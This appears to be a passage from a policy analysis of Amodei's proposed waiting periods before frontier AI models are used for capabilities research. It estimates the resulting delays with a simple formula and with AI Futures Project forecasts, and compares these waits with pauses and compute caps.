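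As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for capabilities research. Amodei proposes a law requiring all frontier companies to wait an initial 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. As he words it, the rule forbids any use of the new model to improve future ones, so a researcher could not even ask it to check a training script. Companies could still use older models as before.

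A simple calculation shows why a wait costs less time than its length suggests. Suppose a new model would make research g times as fast as the old one does. During a wait of w days, researchers with the old model do what would have taken w/g days with the new one, so the wait costs them

lost time = w × (1 − 1/g)

If g is 1.5, a 14-day wait delays progress by 4.7 days. Each new model brings another wait, so the total delay after six such models is four weeks.

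The AI Futures Project has estimated these effects with a much more detailed model of AI progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives the median delay to AI that can fully automate AI research and to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

| Measure | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
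| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same project's model to estimate how much waiting periods would delay superintelligence. They found that a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. They say the delays are this short because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Amodei has argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risks, but Gould and Bostock conclude that these waits would not provide that much time.

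The AI Futures Project estimates that the six-week delay in pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, far less than the waiting period would. The delay happens once, whereas the waiting period applies to model after model. Researchers can also keep improving their methods with existing models during the delay and use the results when training begins in January. By the formula above, a 42-day delay postpones capabilities by 2.5 days if the new model would have made research about 6% faster.

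Lifland thinks the model slightly understates the effect. The estimate also covers only the later start of pretraining, so it leaves out the transfer of more than 100 people, which could slow capabilities research for longer. It also measures only delay. If the six weeks make Anthropic's weights harder to steal, they also make it harder for an outsider to run those weights in a loop as an agent, even if they add only a few days of delay.

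The forecasts behind the estimate of 2 to 3 days are uncertain too. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect AI to be able to replace human AI researchers in 2027, but warn that they published quickly and may have made modelling errors. ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, built a variant in which AI improves more slowly at judging whether a good test result has real value. In that variant, AI reaches the white-collar milestone in February 2029. The date is June 2027 if AI improves at this judgement as fast as in the AI Futures Project's model. Changing this one assumption moves the forecast by 20 months, so the estimate is better evidence that the effect is small than of its exact size.

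Lifland supports waiting periods but would go much further, pausing AI research and development and trying to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Short of a pause, the AI Futures Project favours a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research. In Ho and Whitfill's formula, halving the computing power for experiments slows research to 63% of its previous pace, so a year's progress would take about 19 months. A cap would apply to tools and agents alike, so inspectors would not have to decide whether a program was an agent. They would still have to distinguish research from serving customers, which often runs on the same chips.
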